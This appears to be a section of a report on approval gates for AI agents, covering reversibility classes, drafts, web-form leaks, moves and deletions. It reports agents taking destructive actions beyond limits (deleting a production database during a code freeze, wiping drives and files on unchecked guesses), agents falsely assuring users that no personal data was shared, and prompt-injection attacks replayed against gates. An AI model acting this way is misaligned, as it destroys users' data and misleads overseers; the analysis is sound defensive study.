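These lists rest on more than one criterion. Deletion is included because it can be hard to undo, and sending because the agent is speaking for the user. The agent must also ask at the time before unsubscribing from notifications, although the user can usually subscribe again in a minute. The top level concerns who should perform the act, since the agent may not finish changing a password even with explicit permission.

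The two companies' schemes also differ on uploads. Magentic-UI always asks before it uploads a file, while OpenAI's guide lets the agent upload without asking again if the user's request allowed it. Both positions make sense, since a file may be impossible to recall once someone else has it, but a user who wrote "upload my CV to this site" has already decided. Irreversibility gives the agent a reason to make sure the user has decided, which it can do either by asking again or by checking the original request.

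The lists are easier to apply than the four boundaries because they name specific kinds of action, but they omit some, including opening, labelling and archiving mail. A developer could class archiving as moving a file, which the user can permit in advance. The guide leaves unclear whether that is right, and the lawyer and the shop owner would want different answers.

### Classes of reversibility

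Some steps are harder to undo than others, and the yes-or-no hints can't express how hard. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes. The examples in the table are not from the paper.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent has changed | Act | Search the mailbox |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the person or agent acting can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the user | Archive a message |
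| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Buy a refundable ticket |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Remove the business partner's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Never act without authorisation | Send a reply |

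All three conditions for R1 matter. A log of deleted messages isn't enough if it lists only the subject lines, or if only an administrator can restore the messages. Under the condition about outsiders, deleting a public post doesn't undo its publication.

Moving a message to Trash would be R1 while the owner can still restore it, so the agent could act and report afterwards. That suits the shop owner. The lawyer would still prefer to be asked first, although she would at least learn from a notification that the message had gone.

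A deployment can also lower a step's class by saving the earlier state first. For instance, an agent could save a list of the lawyer's unread messages before opening any, so that it can mark them unread again afterward. If the save fails, the higher class applies again. The scheme doesn't allow this for disclosures, because restoring a saved state doesn't erase what someone has already learned.

Waghmare and Sufi assigned classes to 536 tools on 20 servers and compared them with the classes implied by the protocol's hints. Their conversion puts read-only tools in R0. Of the rest, it puts open-world tools in R4, closed destructive tools in R3, and closed non-destructive tools in R1. No combination of hints gives R2. The two classes differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

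A difference between the hints and the registry matters most when it crosses the line between R1 and R2, because the software asks the user for approval only at R2 and above. The hints and the registry put 61 tools on different sides of that line. Under the registry's ratings, following the hints would have meant asking unnecessarily for 41 of these tools and failing to ask when approval was required for the other 20. The registry rated 14 of those 20 as R4, and the hints labelled ten of the 14 as read-only.

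These counts show that the choice of labels changes what a user gets to approve, but not which labels are right, because an AI system helped to draft the registry. To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, chosen so that the less common classes were well represented, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi is a co-author of the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

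The reviewer agreed with the registry on 58 of the 68 tools it had put in the extreme classes, R0 and R4, but on only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the three middle classes. For R1, he agreed on one tool out of 31 and moved the other 30 above the approval line. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who could reverse it, and whether to allow for possible failures. So the classes seem fairly dependable for searches and sent messages, which few people would hesitate to classify, and least dependable where someone has to judge whether a change can be undone well enough.

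A label may also depend on conditions not included in the tool's name. For example, closing a tab may lose a draft in one browser but not in another. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and claim only that declaring how to recover from a step makes the assumption explicit and testable. They say they have not shown that the registry is accurate or that using it reduces harm.

### Testing the classes on recorded runs

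Another analysis measured how often a gate based on the classes would have stopped an agent. It used 2,158 recorded runs from two collections of agent tests. One consists of customer-service tasks, and the other includes attacks in which text the agent reads contains a hidden instruction. In each run, the calls for which the gate would have required approval were marked.

For comparison, they applied a simpler gate that requires approval for every write and allows every read, which is close to the stored-data boundary. Of the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the call responsible, the class-based gate would have stopped all 29 and the simpler gate 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the class-based gate would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simpler gate 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run each.

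The class-based gate stopped 11 more attacks than the simpler gate and asked only nine more questions. All 11 extra cases depended on the gate tracking each session and treating a web page fetch as a possible leak once the agent had read any data. When the gate treated web pages as ordinary reading, it stopped 18 of the 29 attacks and asked 1,891 questions, almost exactly the same as the simpler gate. The replay is therefore better evidence for paying attention to outside contact, even by steps that only read, than for grading steps by how well people can reverse them.

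The replay also has limits as a test of approval. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the replay leaves out another 18 successful attacks that couldn't be linked to a particular call. A recorded run continues past the point where a user might have refused, so the replay can count the approval questions but can't show whether people would have answered them well.

### Searching for a way back

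A program can also look for a way to undo a call at the moment the agent proposes it, instead of looking up a class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that does this. Someone first writes down, for each tool that changes something, how to reverse it and how confident they are in that entry, as a number *w* between 0 and 1. The gate then checks the entries against the current state of the data and gives each undoing step a score:

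- If another tool exactly reverses the call, the score is *w*.
- If the call is reversible only while some condition holds, the score is *w* while it holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool makes up for the call at some loss, the score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- If the call uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

When undoing a call takes several steps, the whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

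Suppose an agent proposes to trash a newsletter and cancel the paid subscription behind it. The newsletter can be restored for 30 days, and with a *w* of 0.99 that step scores 0.99. Renewing the subscription incurs a fee, which the person who wrote the entry counted as a loss of 0.2, so with a *w* of 0.95 the cancellation scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The sequence therefore scores 0.76, and the gate blocks it because of the subscription. A user can check the reason given for the score, but the score is only as reliable as the entries, because the gate never tests the undoing steps.

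Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were clearest for the airline, where four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models did worse with the gate. In the shop, five of the six models did worse, one of them by 0.24.

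It isn't clear that the search for a way back produced even the airline gains. A further test on one model kept only the entries that were exact reversals. The airline had none, so the gate blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that makes many wrong bookings may simply do better when its bookings are blocked. The scores also measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so they can't show how many blocked calls would have done damage.

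In the shop, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. These score 0 because they have effects outside the system, but customers legitimately request them. Kang and colleagues consider these blocked requests a plausible explanation for the losses. The version they tested refused such calls outright. They also built one that asks the customer to confirm, but their records of its results were too inconsistent to report. That version is closer to what "ask before acting" requires, because it lets a customer who requested a return approve it instead of blocking the return.

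## Drafts and other preparatory steps

Much of an agent's work is preparation for a later step, such as drafting a reply before sending it or filling in a form before submitting it. Preparation is usually safe, which is why many users let an agent write mail but not send it. But some preparatory steps already have the effect that the user wanted to approve beforehand.

### Three meanings of "draft"

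Suppose the agent writes "Yes, we'll take them" in reply to the candle supplier. "Draft" can mean the text itself, which the agent could show the shop owner in their chat without touching his mailbox. It can also mean an item saved in the Drafts folder, which certain people can open and send. Or it can mean a stage in replying to the supplier, a task the agent may never finish.

The shop owner worries only about the stored draft, because his business partner can't send text that exists only in the owner's chat with the agent. The agent can respect his wish without asking him anything by showing him the text in that chat. A user who says "don't start answering the supplier yet" is concerned with when work on the reply begins, and might object even to the agent showing a draft in the chat.

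### Why an unsent acceptance accepts nothing

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several things a person does in speaking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*. A locutionary act is producing words with a certain content. An illocutionary act also has a force, such as promising or warning. Someone who says he will be home for dinner, first as a promise and later as a mere statement, performs the same locutionary act twice but two different illocutionary acts. A perlocutionary act is affecting people by speaking, as when a warning about thin ice persuades someone to keep off it.

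If the agent sends its reply, it says that the shop will take the candles (locutionary), accepts the offer (illocutionary) and perhaps leads the supplier to turn another buyer away (perlocutionary). The draft contains the same words, but the words alone are not an acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a man who says in his sleep, "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower", and promises nothing. Similarly, someone who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" may say something true without asserting it. The unsent reply also has a meaning, but the agent hasn't yet addressed it to the supplier.

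The draft is not what Austin called a misfire, an attempted act that fails, such as a shipboard wedding conducted by the purser instead of the captain. An agent that saves a draft hasn't tried to accept anything. (Austin thought of locutionary acts as abstracted from illocutionary ones, so he might not have counted drafting as a full locutionary act either. The draft fails to accept the offer in any case.)

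A draft can do harm even though it doesn't commit the shop to anything, because readers can take the same words differently. When the agent shows the owner a draft that says "Yes, we'll take them," it is proposing what to say. If the partner finds that draft in the Drafts folder, they may read it as the owner's decision.

### Drafting and then sending

By Goldman's "and then" test, drafting and sending are successive acts, because the agent writes the reply and then sends it. It doesn't send the reply by writing it. Davidson would also count two actions, because the agent emits two calls. On the component view, both can be parts of the larger action of answering the supplier, but that action isn't complete until the agent sends the reply.

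An ordinary draft stays where it is until someone sends it, unlike a message in Trash, which Gmail deletes on a schedule. An approval gate can therefore let the agent draft freely and still protect the owner, provided that sending requires separate approval. The draft stage gives no protection if the agent's software treats "manage drafts" as one permission that includes sending them, or if the agent uses a tool that composes and sends a message in a single call.

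A useful test is to imagine that the agent is switched off right after the step, while everyone else carries on as usual. If the effect the user cares about would still happen, the step is more than preparation. An ordinary draft in the lawyer's mailbox is only preparation, because nothing happens until she reads it and decides. The four kinds of step below can be more than preparation.

### Text typed into a web form

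An agent can send data by typing into a web form, even if it never clicks "Submit", so a half-completed form is not always a draft. The page can run scripts that capture each key press and immediately send the text to a server, which may belong to a tracking company rather than to the site.

Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, had an automated browser visit 15,000 websites and fill in forms without submitting them. They searched its outgoing traffic for the text it had entered, including encoded and scrambled versions. On at least 3.18 per cent of the sites, a script captured key presses and sent the captured data to a third party. Third parties received general form text on 2.09 per cent of sites, email addresses on 1.09 per cent, phone numbers on 0.15 per cent, and passwords on 0.01 per cent.

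Munir and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound, since a script may disguise text in a way their search would miss. They also left out scripts that read a box after the typing has finished, and text that a site's own scripts send to the site itself. Senol, Acar and colleagues found a problem of similar size in an earlier study, *Leaky Forms* (2022). They crawled the 100,000 most popular websites and found trackers collecting email addresses before the form was submitted on 1,844 sites when they visited from the EU and on 2,950 when they visited from the US.

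An agent working from screenshots can see a form's boxes, labels and button, but not its network traffic. To find out whether the form sends text before the button is pressed, the agent would have to inspect the page's scripts, or enter made-up text first and watch what leaves the browser, and many agents have no tool for either.

Suppose the lawyer's agent types a client's phone number into a form whose script transmits entries before the form is submitted. For Davidson, typing the number is disclosing it. For Goldman, the typing causally generates a disclosure, and the script is the generating condition. On the component view, the typing is the first part of a disclosure that is complete when the number reaches the server, probably within a second. On all three views, an agent that plans to ask for approval just before clicking "Submit" is making a mistake, because it will have disclosed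 the number by then.

Neither study used AI agents, so the figures show how often typing transmits text, not how often agents overlook this. *AgentTell* (2026) suggests that agents do overlook a related kind of leak, in which a browser agent reveals private facts through the pages it opens. In 34.5 per cent of 4,663 sessions with such a leak, the agent's final reply assured the user that it had disclosed no personal details. In one session, Claude opened a help guide for Premium customers, then told the user that it hadn't shared the name of their plan with the website, although the site's log had recorded the request for the Premium guide.

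That agent knew which page it had requested and from whom, but did not recognise that requesting the page revealed the plan to the site. This mistake differs from missing a hidden script, so showing an agent more of the traffic might fix the problem with forms but wouldn't necessarily fix this one. The result also means that a user shouldn't rely on an agent's assurance that it has kept something private.

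### OpenAI's rule on typing

OpenAI's guide defines transmission as any step that shares user data with a third party, and adds that "Typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmission." The agent must therefore get consent before typing sensitive data into a web form, unless the user already gave narrow, specific permission in the request.

This is often false of web forms. Munir and colleagues detected no such capture on about 97 per cent of their sites. But the agent usually can't tell which sites are the exceptions, and once a phone number has left the browser, nobody can retrieve it. If a rule treats every form as if it captures data, the agent doesn't have to work out which ones do.

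The rule is an exception to OpenAI's advice to finish the safe work before asking. It needn't add a question, because the agent already has to confirm before submitting the form and can instead ask once, before typing, for permission to enter the data and submit it. The user then can't review the completed form before agreeing, so the question has to include enough detail to make up for that. OpenAI requires the agent to state what data it will share, who will receive it and why.

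OpenAI's list of sensitive information includes contact details, so even an ordinary restaurant booking with a name and mobile number falls under the rule. A user can avoid the interruption by writing "book it under my name and give them my mobile number" at the start.

Two of OpenAI's examples for developers place the check at different points. In one, the agent creates a visitor badge, and the software checks the name before letting the agent type it. In the other, a booking demo, the agent fills in a reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. That order is fine for the demo's fictional details, but a developer who copied it for real customers would be asking too late under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI included the rule in its guidance for GPT-5.4 and repeats it in the current guide, whose examples use GPT-6.2 models.

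The guide's stipulations settle only the cases they name. It also counts visiting a web address that embeds sensitive data, such as a link containing the user's email address. It is much less clear whether the address of a help page for Premium customers embeds the user's plan, and the agent in *AgentTell* could have read the rule and still gone ahead.

### Drafts that other people can open

The tool name "create draft" doesn't indicate who can see the draft or whether deleted text is kept. When the agent saves a draft in the shop owner's account, his partner can see it too. In a document that several people edit at once, colleagues may even be able to watch the agent write, and the version history may keep a sentence after the agent deletes it.

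The agent can often find out who has access to a document by checking its sharing settings. A mailbox is harder, because two people may share a password, and the account then looks as if one person uses it. Even if the agent knew everyone who could read the mailbox, it wouldn't know that one of them sends whatever is in Drafts. It would have to ask the owner, or notice from old mail that replies tend to go out soon after someone else drafts them.

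On all three theories, the agent shows the partner the draft by saving it. For Davidson, the saving and the showing are one action. For Goldman, the saving generates the showing. On the component view, the showing includes both the saving and the draft's appearance in the partner's folder. So if the draft names a client whose business is confidential, saving it is a disclosure or brings one about, even if nobody sends the draft.

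If the partner sends the draft, the agent hasn't sent it on any of the three views, though it may have helped cause the sending. The rule "ask before you send anything" therefore doesn't apply, and neither does the broader rule about steps that would lead to the agent sending something. The owner needs a rule about the result instead, such as "Ask before doing anything that could lead to a customer getting a message I haven't seen." Under this rule, the agent has to consider what the partner is likely to do.

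None of the experiments described so far varied who could open a draft, so it's unknown how often agents would check.

### Draft pull requests

A pull request is a proposal to change a software project. Services such as GitHub let a developer mark one as a draft to show colleagues that it isn't ready for review. Depending on how the project is set up, opening a draft pull request can still notify people who follow the project, make the changed code visible to anyone with access, and start automated jobs. These jobs may only run tests, but they may also use paid computing time or put a trial version of a website online.

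Austin's distinction helps explain why the label "draft" is misleading. Marking a pull request as a draft withholds one illocutionary act, asking for a review. Opening the pull request still publishes the changes and sends notifications, and automated jobs still run unless someone has written them to check for the label.

The agent can see the draft setting in its own call. It can often read the files that define the project's automated jobs, since they usually sit alongside the code, so if it misses them, it has failed to check. It may not be able to see who receives notifications, or settings that only an administrator can open. Suppose opening the request triggers a job that puts a trial website online. On the coarse-grained view, opening the request and publishing the website are the same action. On the fine-grained view, opening the request is a separate action that generates the publishing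 through the job's settings. On the component view, the publishing is a longer action that continues until the job finishes.

All three views therefore imply that agents will wrongly decide this step needs no approval more often than they will for an ordinary local edit, because the word "draft" in the call is accurate and reassuring. All three also support the same remedy, which is for the agent to keep its changes in a separate copy on the user's machine. This prepares the same code without starting any jobs on the project's server.

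### Scheduled messages

Scheduling a reply is closer to moving a message to Trash than to saving a draft, because the mail service will send the reply even if the agent is switched off after scheduling it. Like a draft, a scheduled message often appears in mail programs as still waiting, and the user can usually cancel it, but sending it requires no further call from the agent. The gate therefore has to hold the call that schedules it.

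Suppose that on Friday morning the agent schedules an acceptance to a supplier for Monday at nine. Davidson would say that the sending took place on Friday. On the component view, it lasts from Friday until Monday, and Bennett would say that Friday's action became a sending on Monday. The difference matters if the owner said "don't send anything before Monday". The owner probably cares when the supplier gets the message, and the agent can check this from the delivery time in its scheduling call.

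Circumstances may change before a delayed reply is delivered. The supplier's offer is open only until Friday, so a reply delivered on Monday will have nothing left to accept. It will misfire in Austin's sense, and the owner may believe he has bought 300 candles when he hasn't. The agent can foresee this by comparing two dates it already has. It can't foresee that the manager will reject the offer over the weekend, so it should tell the owner when the message will go and how to cancel it.

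### Closing a tab can destroy a draft

An agent can also do harm when it cleans up after its preparations. If a half-written message exists only in a browser tab, closing the tab may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in three browsers with a form they had built. The form had four plain text boxes, which differed in how the page saved the text, and a rich-text editor (one that allows formatting) that saved nothing. They entered two drafts in each field, closed the tab and tried to recover the text, then repeated every test.

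| How the page saves the text | Open the address again, all three browsers | Restore the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restore the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box, not at all | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain box, for the browser session only | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain box, on the computer after every edit | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain box, on the computer after the first edit only | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
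| Rich-text editor, not at all | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Closing the whole browser lost more text than closing a tab. When Waghmare and Sufi restarted Chromium and Firefox with the same user profile, only the box that saved after every edit restored the full text. With a fresh profile, which some agents use for each task, none of the boxes restored anything. They didn't test restarts in Safari, or test the rich-text editor after a restart in any browser.

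The differences between browsers may come from the test setup, since Chromium and Firefox ran without a visible window, while Safari ran on an ordinary desktop with a different method of entering text. The tests also left out drafts stored on a service's own server, as webmail drafts commonly are, so the results don't show what would happen to a saved draft in Gmail.

Even so, they show that an agent can't tell much from the name "close tab". It can see that a box contains text, but not whether closing the tab will destroy that text, which depends on how the page saves it and how someone later tries to recover it. The easiest precaution is to leave the tab open. All the drafts survived in the Chromium and Firefox runs where the tab stayed open. If the agent has to close the tab, it can copy the text somewhere safe first.

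### Asking before harmless preparation

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ask for approval of preparation that affects nobody. If it asks the lawyer "May I draft a reply?" for each of forty messages, she has to answer forty questions about drafts she will read anyway. The questions also come too early, since she can't judge wording that doesn't exist yet.

The recorded runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed give some idea of how often approval gates would interrupt an agent's work. Of the runs without an attack, 770 had completed their task. A gate requiring approval before every write would have left only 118 of these uninterrupted, and their class-based gate 119. A gate requiring approval only before high-severity calls would have left 312 uninterrupted, but would have stopped only 9 of the 29 attacks, half as many as the gate on every write. These figures cover all kinds of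 writes and don't separate out drafts.

The agent can often avoid both mistakes by choosing where to prepare its work. It can write the reply in the chat, list the details it plans to enter in a form, or keep its code changes on the user's own machine. The user can then read the finished work and answer one question about it before it reaches the partner, the website or the project.

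## Moves and deletions

Moving one file can overwrite another, and several everyday commands delete things without having "delete" in their names. An agent can therefore destroy files even under a rule that it must ask before deleting any. People often set that rule but let the agent move and rename files freely, since a moved file still exists somewhere.

### Moving a file onto an existing name

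Suppose the agent is tidying the shop owner's computer and finds a newly downloaded file called orders.csv. It runs "mv orders.csv Accounts" to move the file into his Accounts folder (mv is the standard move command on Macs and Linux machines). That folder already contains a different orders.csv, in which he has typed two years of telephone orders, and he has no backup.

| Act | Arises from | Generating condition | How the agent could check |
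|---|---|---|---|
| Emitting the call | Nothing (the root) | None | Not applicable |
| Relocating the new file | Emitting the call | Accounts is an existing folder that the agent may write to | List the folder that should contain Accounts |
| Overwriting the old file | Relocating the new file | Accounts already contains an orders.csv, and the command replaces it | List Accounts and read the command's documentation |
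| Destroying the only copy of the telephone orders | Overwriting the old file | No other copy exists | Search for copies, or ask the owner |

The first two links are causal generation. The last is simple generation, because it depends only on there being no other copy.

Changing one condition changes what the agent does with the same call. If the owner has a backup, the agent overwrites the old file but doesn't destroy the only copy of the orders. If Accounts contains no orders.csv, the agent overwrites nothing. If there is no Accounts folder, the agent renames the file "Accounts" and leaves it where it was, according to The Open Group's *mv*, the published standard for the command.

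The agent could list two folders to check whether Accounts exists and what it contains. It would be harder to establish whether another copy exists, because a search can't rule out one on a memory stick in a drawer. The agent should therefore treat overwriting as destruction unless it has made a copy itself.

The standard's developers included an option, "-i", that makes "mv" prompt before replacing an existing file, to help users avoid "accidentally unlinking files when moving others". Without that option, "mv" prompts only if the existing file is write-protected and the command is taking its input from a terminal. An agent's software often runs commands without a terminal, so "mv" can replace even a write-protected file without prompting.

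Other move commands behave differently, as Microsoft's *Move-Item*, Microsoft's page on the older Windows "move" command and GNU's *mv* show.

| Command | If a file of that name already exists at the destination |
|---|---|
| "mv" | Usually replaces it without asking |
| "mv -i" | Asks first |
| "mv --backup" (the GNU version) | Replaces it but keeps a copy |
| "move" in the Windows Command Prompt | Asks first, unless it runs from a batch script or with "/y" |
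| "Move-Item" in PowerShell | Reports an error, unless the command includes "-Force" |

In PowerShell on Windows, "mv" is another name for Move-Item. The agent's command would fail there and leave the telephone orders intact, but on a Mac it would destroy them. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

### Between disks, into shared folders and into Trash

Microsoft describes a moved item as "added to the new location and deleted from its original location". If every move includes a deletion, a rule to "ask before deleting" covers every move, which few users intend. Users usually care about losing the contents, so a better rule is "ask before destroying the last copy".

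A move within one disk normally changes only where the file is listed. To move a file to another disk, the software removes any file already at the destination, copies the new one there, and then removes the original. These three operations are listed as separate commands in OpenBSD's manual.

The order matters if the copy fails. Suppose Accounts is on an external disk that fills up halfway through. Under the Open Group's standard, the downloaded file is still safe in its old place, because "mv" removes it only after a complete copy. But "mv" has already deleted the telephone orders, and nothing has replaced them.

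A move between disks can also change who may open the file, because the copy may not keep the original's owner or permissions. In that case "mv" prints a message but still returns a success code, so an agent that checks only the code will miss the change.

Moving a file into a shared folder can give more people access to it. If a lawyer's agent files a client's letter in a folder that she shares with another firm, that firm may be able to read it at once because of the folder's sharing settings, even though the agent never changed them. Moving the letter back restores the original access but doesn't undo any disclosure. Moving a file out of a shared folder may look like a deletion to colleagues who were using it.

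Moving something to Trash is a delayed deletion if a program empties Trash on a schedule, as Gmail does after 30 days. If nothing empties Trash automatically, as on some computers, the action is closer to an ordinary move. Moving something to any other folder that a scheduled job clears is also a delayed deletion, so an agent that moves old invoices into a temporary folder may have started deleting them.

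### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. He later started a Hacker News discussion about what happened, and frontpage carries a copy of it. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent found it couldn't rename the folder it was in, so it ran one command to create the new folder alongside the current one, then another to move everything into it.

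Gupta couldn't find the new folder afterwards, so he asked the agent to undo its changes. The agent failed to find the files and told him, "I have lost your data." It added that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently and that it had misread its move commands as successful.

Gupta's explanation, summarised in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), is that the folder never existed. When the destination of a Windows "move" doesn't exist, the command renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last.

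If he is right, the first condition in the act tree for a move was not met, because the folder did not exist. The agent believed it was putting files into a folder, but the same command renamed the first file and then destroyed it by renaming the second to the same name.

There are good reasons to doubt that the files were overwritten, however. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command and had prepared the analysis with AI's help. According to Microsoft's page on "move", the command asks for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it is run from a batch script, though one commenter suggested that the agent might have been running its commands through such a script. But the same commenter said that "move" refuses to move several files to a single file name, and cmd.konomi.app's tutorial *Move to a Different Directory* also warns of an error in this case.

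The agent may not have used that command. An editor's note in the AI Incident Database describes the log attached to Gupta's bug report as a PowerShell conversation. If the agent's commands also ran in PowerShell, "move" would have meant Move-Item. By Microsoft's account, Move-Item would have given the first file the missing folder's name and left the others where they were. A commenter who examined the output also pointed out that repeated overwriting should have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project", but found no such file.

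It isn't clear what happened to the files, but the agent moved them without confirming that the new folder existed, which a single listing could have shown. It may not have been able to check, because it told Gupta that its security settings stopped it from searching outside the project folder. In that case, it should have chosen a destination inside the project or asked him to confirm that the folder was there.

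An approval gate would probably not have saved the files, because Gupta had requested the move and the command looked like it would do that. A rule to ask before deleting wouldn't have stopped the agent either, because it didn't expect to delete anything.

### Six kinds of deletion

"Delete" covers several act-types, which differ in what is left afterwards.

| Kind | What happens | What can bring the contents back |
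|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The item leaves the view people normally use, as when the agent archives a message | Looking in the right place |
| Unlinking | The file loses one of its names | Another name for the same file |
| Trashing | The item moves to a holding area | Restoring it before anyone or anything empties the area |
| Purging | The item leaves the holding area, or skips it | A backup |
| Overwriting | New contents replace the old ones under the same name | A backup or version history |
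| Letting something expire | A scheduled process removes the item while the agent does nothing | Whatever that process leaves behind |

On Unix-like systems, a file can have several names, called links. According to The Open Group's *unlink*, the system frees a file's contents only when its last link is gone and no program has the file open. The same command therefore leaves the contents intact if it removes one of two names, but destroys them if it removes the last one. The outcome depends on the number of links, which doesn't appear in the command.

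Overwriting is the easiest kind of deletion to miss, because a folder listing still shows the same file names. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reported that an agent in Google's coding tool ran a command to rewrite some files but emptied them instead, and that the tool's Undo button didn't restore them. A reply on Google's forum said the problem couldn't be reproduced, so this is only one user's account. It still illustrates why an agent should check a rewritten file's contents and not just that the file exists.

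An agent can also overwrite text in a step it treats as only a move or an edit. In *Agent and model consistently misunderstand concept of "moving" code/files*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that agents asked to move tested code rewrite it in the process. A language model can generate the text again at the new location instead of copying it, and if the new version differs slightly, the original wording is lost once the agent removes the original. In the Hacker News discussion, a GitHub Copilot user described an agent that mangled a file, said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, and then no longer had enough of the original in its context to do so.

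### Letting something expire

Suppose the lawyer moved a client's message to the trash by mistake three weeks ago. The agent notices it while sorting her mailbox but does nothing, and Gmail permanently deletes it nine days later. The rule "ask before deleting" doesn't apply because the agent took no step that led to the loss, so there was no tool call for an approval gate to hold.

Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a gardener lets a neighbour's plants die by not watering them. The plants would also have lived if the King had watered them, but nobody says the King killed them. A common answer is that the gardener's omission counts because watering the plants was the gardener's job. By that standard, the agent let the message be lost only if watching for such messages was part of its job. A lawyer who wants this protection has to assign the duty, for example by writing "Tell me about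 any client messages in Trash before they expire."

Some apparent omissions still involve a call that a gate can hold for approval. If an agent cancels the payment for online storage or switches off a nightly backup, the files may disappear weeks later without any further call. The agent should tell the user what the cancellation will do ("your photos will be deleted in 60 days"), not just that it ends a payment.

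### "Clean up" and "reset"

When a user asks an agent to clean something up, the agent has to choose how, and that often means deleting things. Agents also clean up without being asked. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user reported that an agent had moved a folder and then decided to delete the empty original. A mistake with quotation marks shortened the folder's path to "C:\", the root of the main disk. The user lost about 200 gigabytes and had to reinstall Windows.

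Another user, in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, suspected a similar fault after an agent cleaning up a small temporary folder seemed to delete a whole workspace. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI confirmed a related problem in a July 2026 statement that Willison reposted. GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to point HOME, the setting that stores the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access, without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what the agent can reach) or automatic review.

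These agents knew that they were deleting something but were wrong about what it was. Almost anyone would have said yes if asked, "May I delete the empty folder?" To prevent this kind of loss, an approval gate has to show the location that the command will reach once the software has processed its quotation marks and settings, along with the number and size of the files there.

A reset can discard whatever has changed since the state it restores, though its name suggests a repair. Git, for example, stores a project's history as saved versions called commits. A hard reset returns the project's files to an earlier commit and throws away any uncommitted edits. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion said that Claude had tried this without first checking whether all the uncommitted changes were its own. Another said that Claude had used a hard reset to fix a commit containing unrelated files,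 and that recovering the work had taken some knowledge of Git.

Milder resets can lose work too. Before making a commit, a programmer stages, or selects, the changes to include. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that unstages changes while leaving the files alone. When the programmer had edited a file after staging it, staging it again selected the newer version instead of the one originally staged.

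### Two databases

In the same month as the Gemini CLI incident, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database (one holding the live data that customers use) belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. WinBuzzer quotes him as saying "you can't overwrite a production database", so he described the loss as an overwrite as well as a deletion. He eventually recovered the data.

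Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the loss to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production while it was doing development work. This explains how the agent could reach the data, but not why it issued the command. The AI Incident Database's entry records that the agent acted during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. To know that the freeze ruled the command out, the agent only had to recognise it as a change, not specifically as a deletion. The agent may have misclassified the command, but the loss could be explained equally well if it ignored the freeze or lost track of it.

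In April 2026, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, a Cursor agent working in the company's staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing) deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database and its backups. The agent later wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging.

An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but this one fits the command, which was explicitly a deletion. The agent correctly identified the act as a deletion but was wrong about what the volume contained. Requiring approval for deletions would have paused the call, though the reviewer would also have needed to know that production was using the volume.

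Both cases support limiting what an agent can access as well as telling it when to ask for approval. Neither agent could have destroyed the production data without access to it, no matter how the agent classified the step.

### Confirming deletions but not moves

OpenAI's guide requires an agent to confirm every deletion just before it happens, but lets users approve moves and renames in their original request. Approval in advance is sensible for most moves. If the agent renames "scan0041.pdf" to "lease.pdf" and no file already has that name, nothing is lost and the owner can easily change it back. Asking about each of 200 such files would waste the owner's time.

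The ranking fails for moves that destroy or disclose something, though the guide's other rules cover some of these. The guide counts changes in access as transmission, so an agent about to put a client's letter in a shared folder should still ask if it notices that other people use the folder. The guide is less clear about moving a file to the trash, which could count as either "moving files" or "deleting local or cloud data", because it gives opposite instructions for the two.

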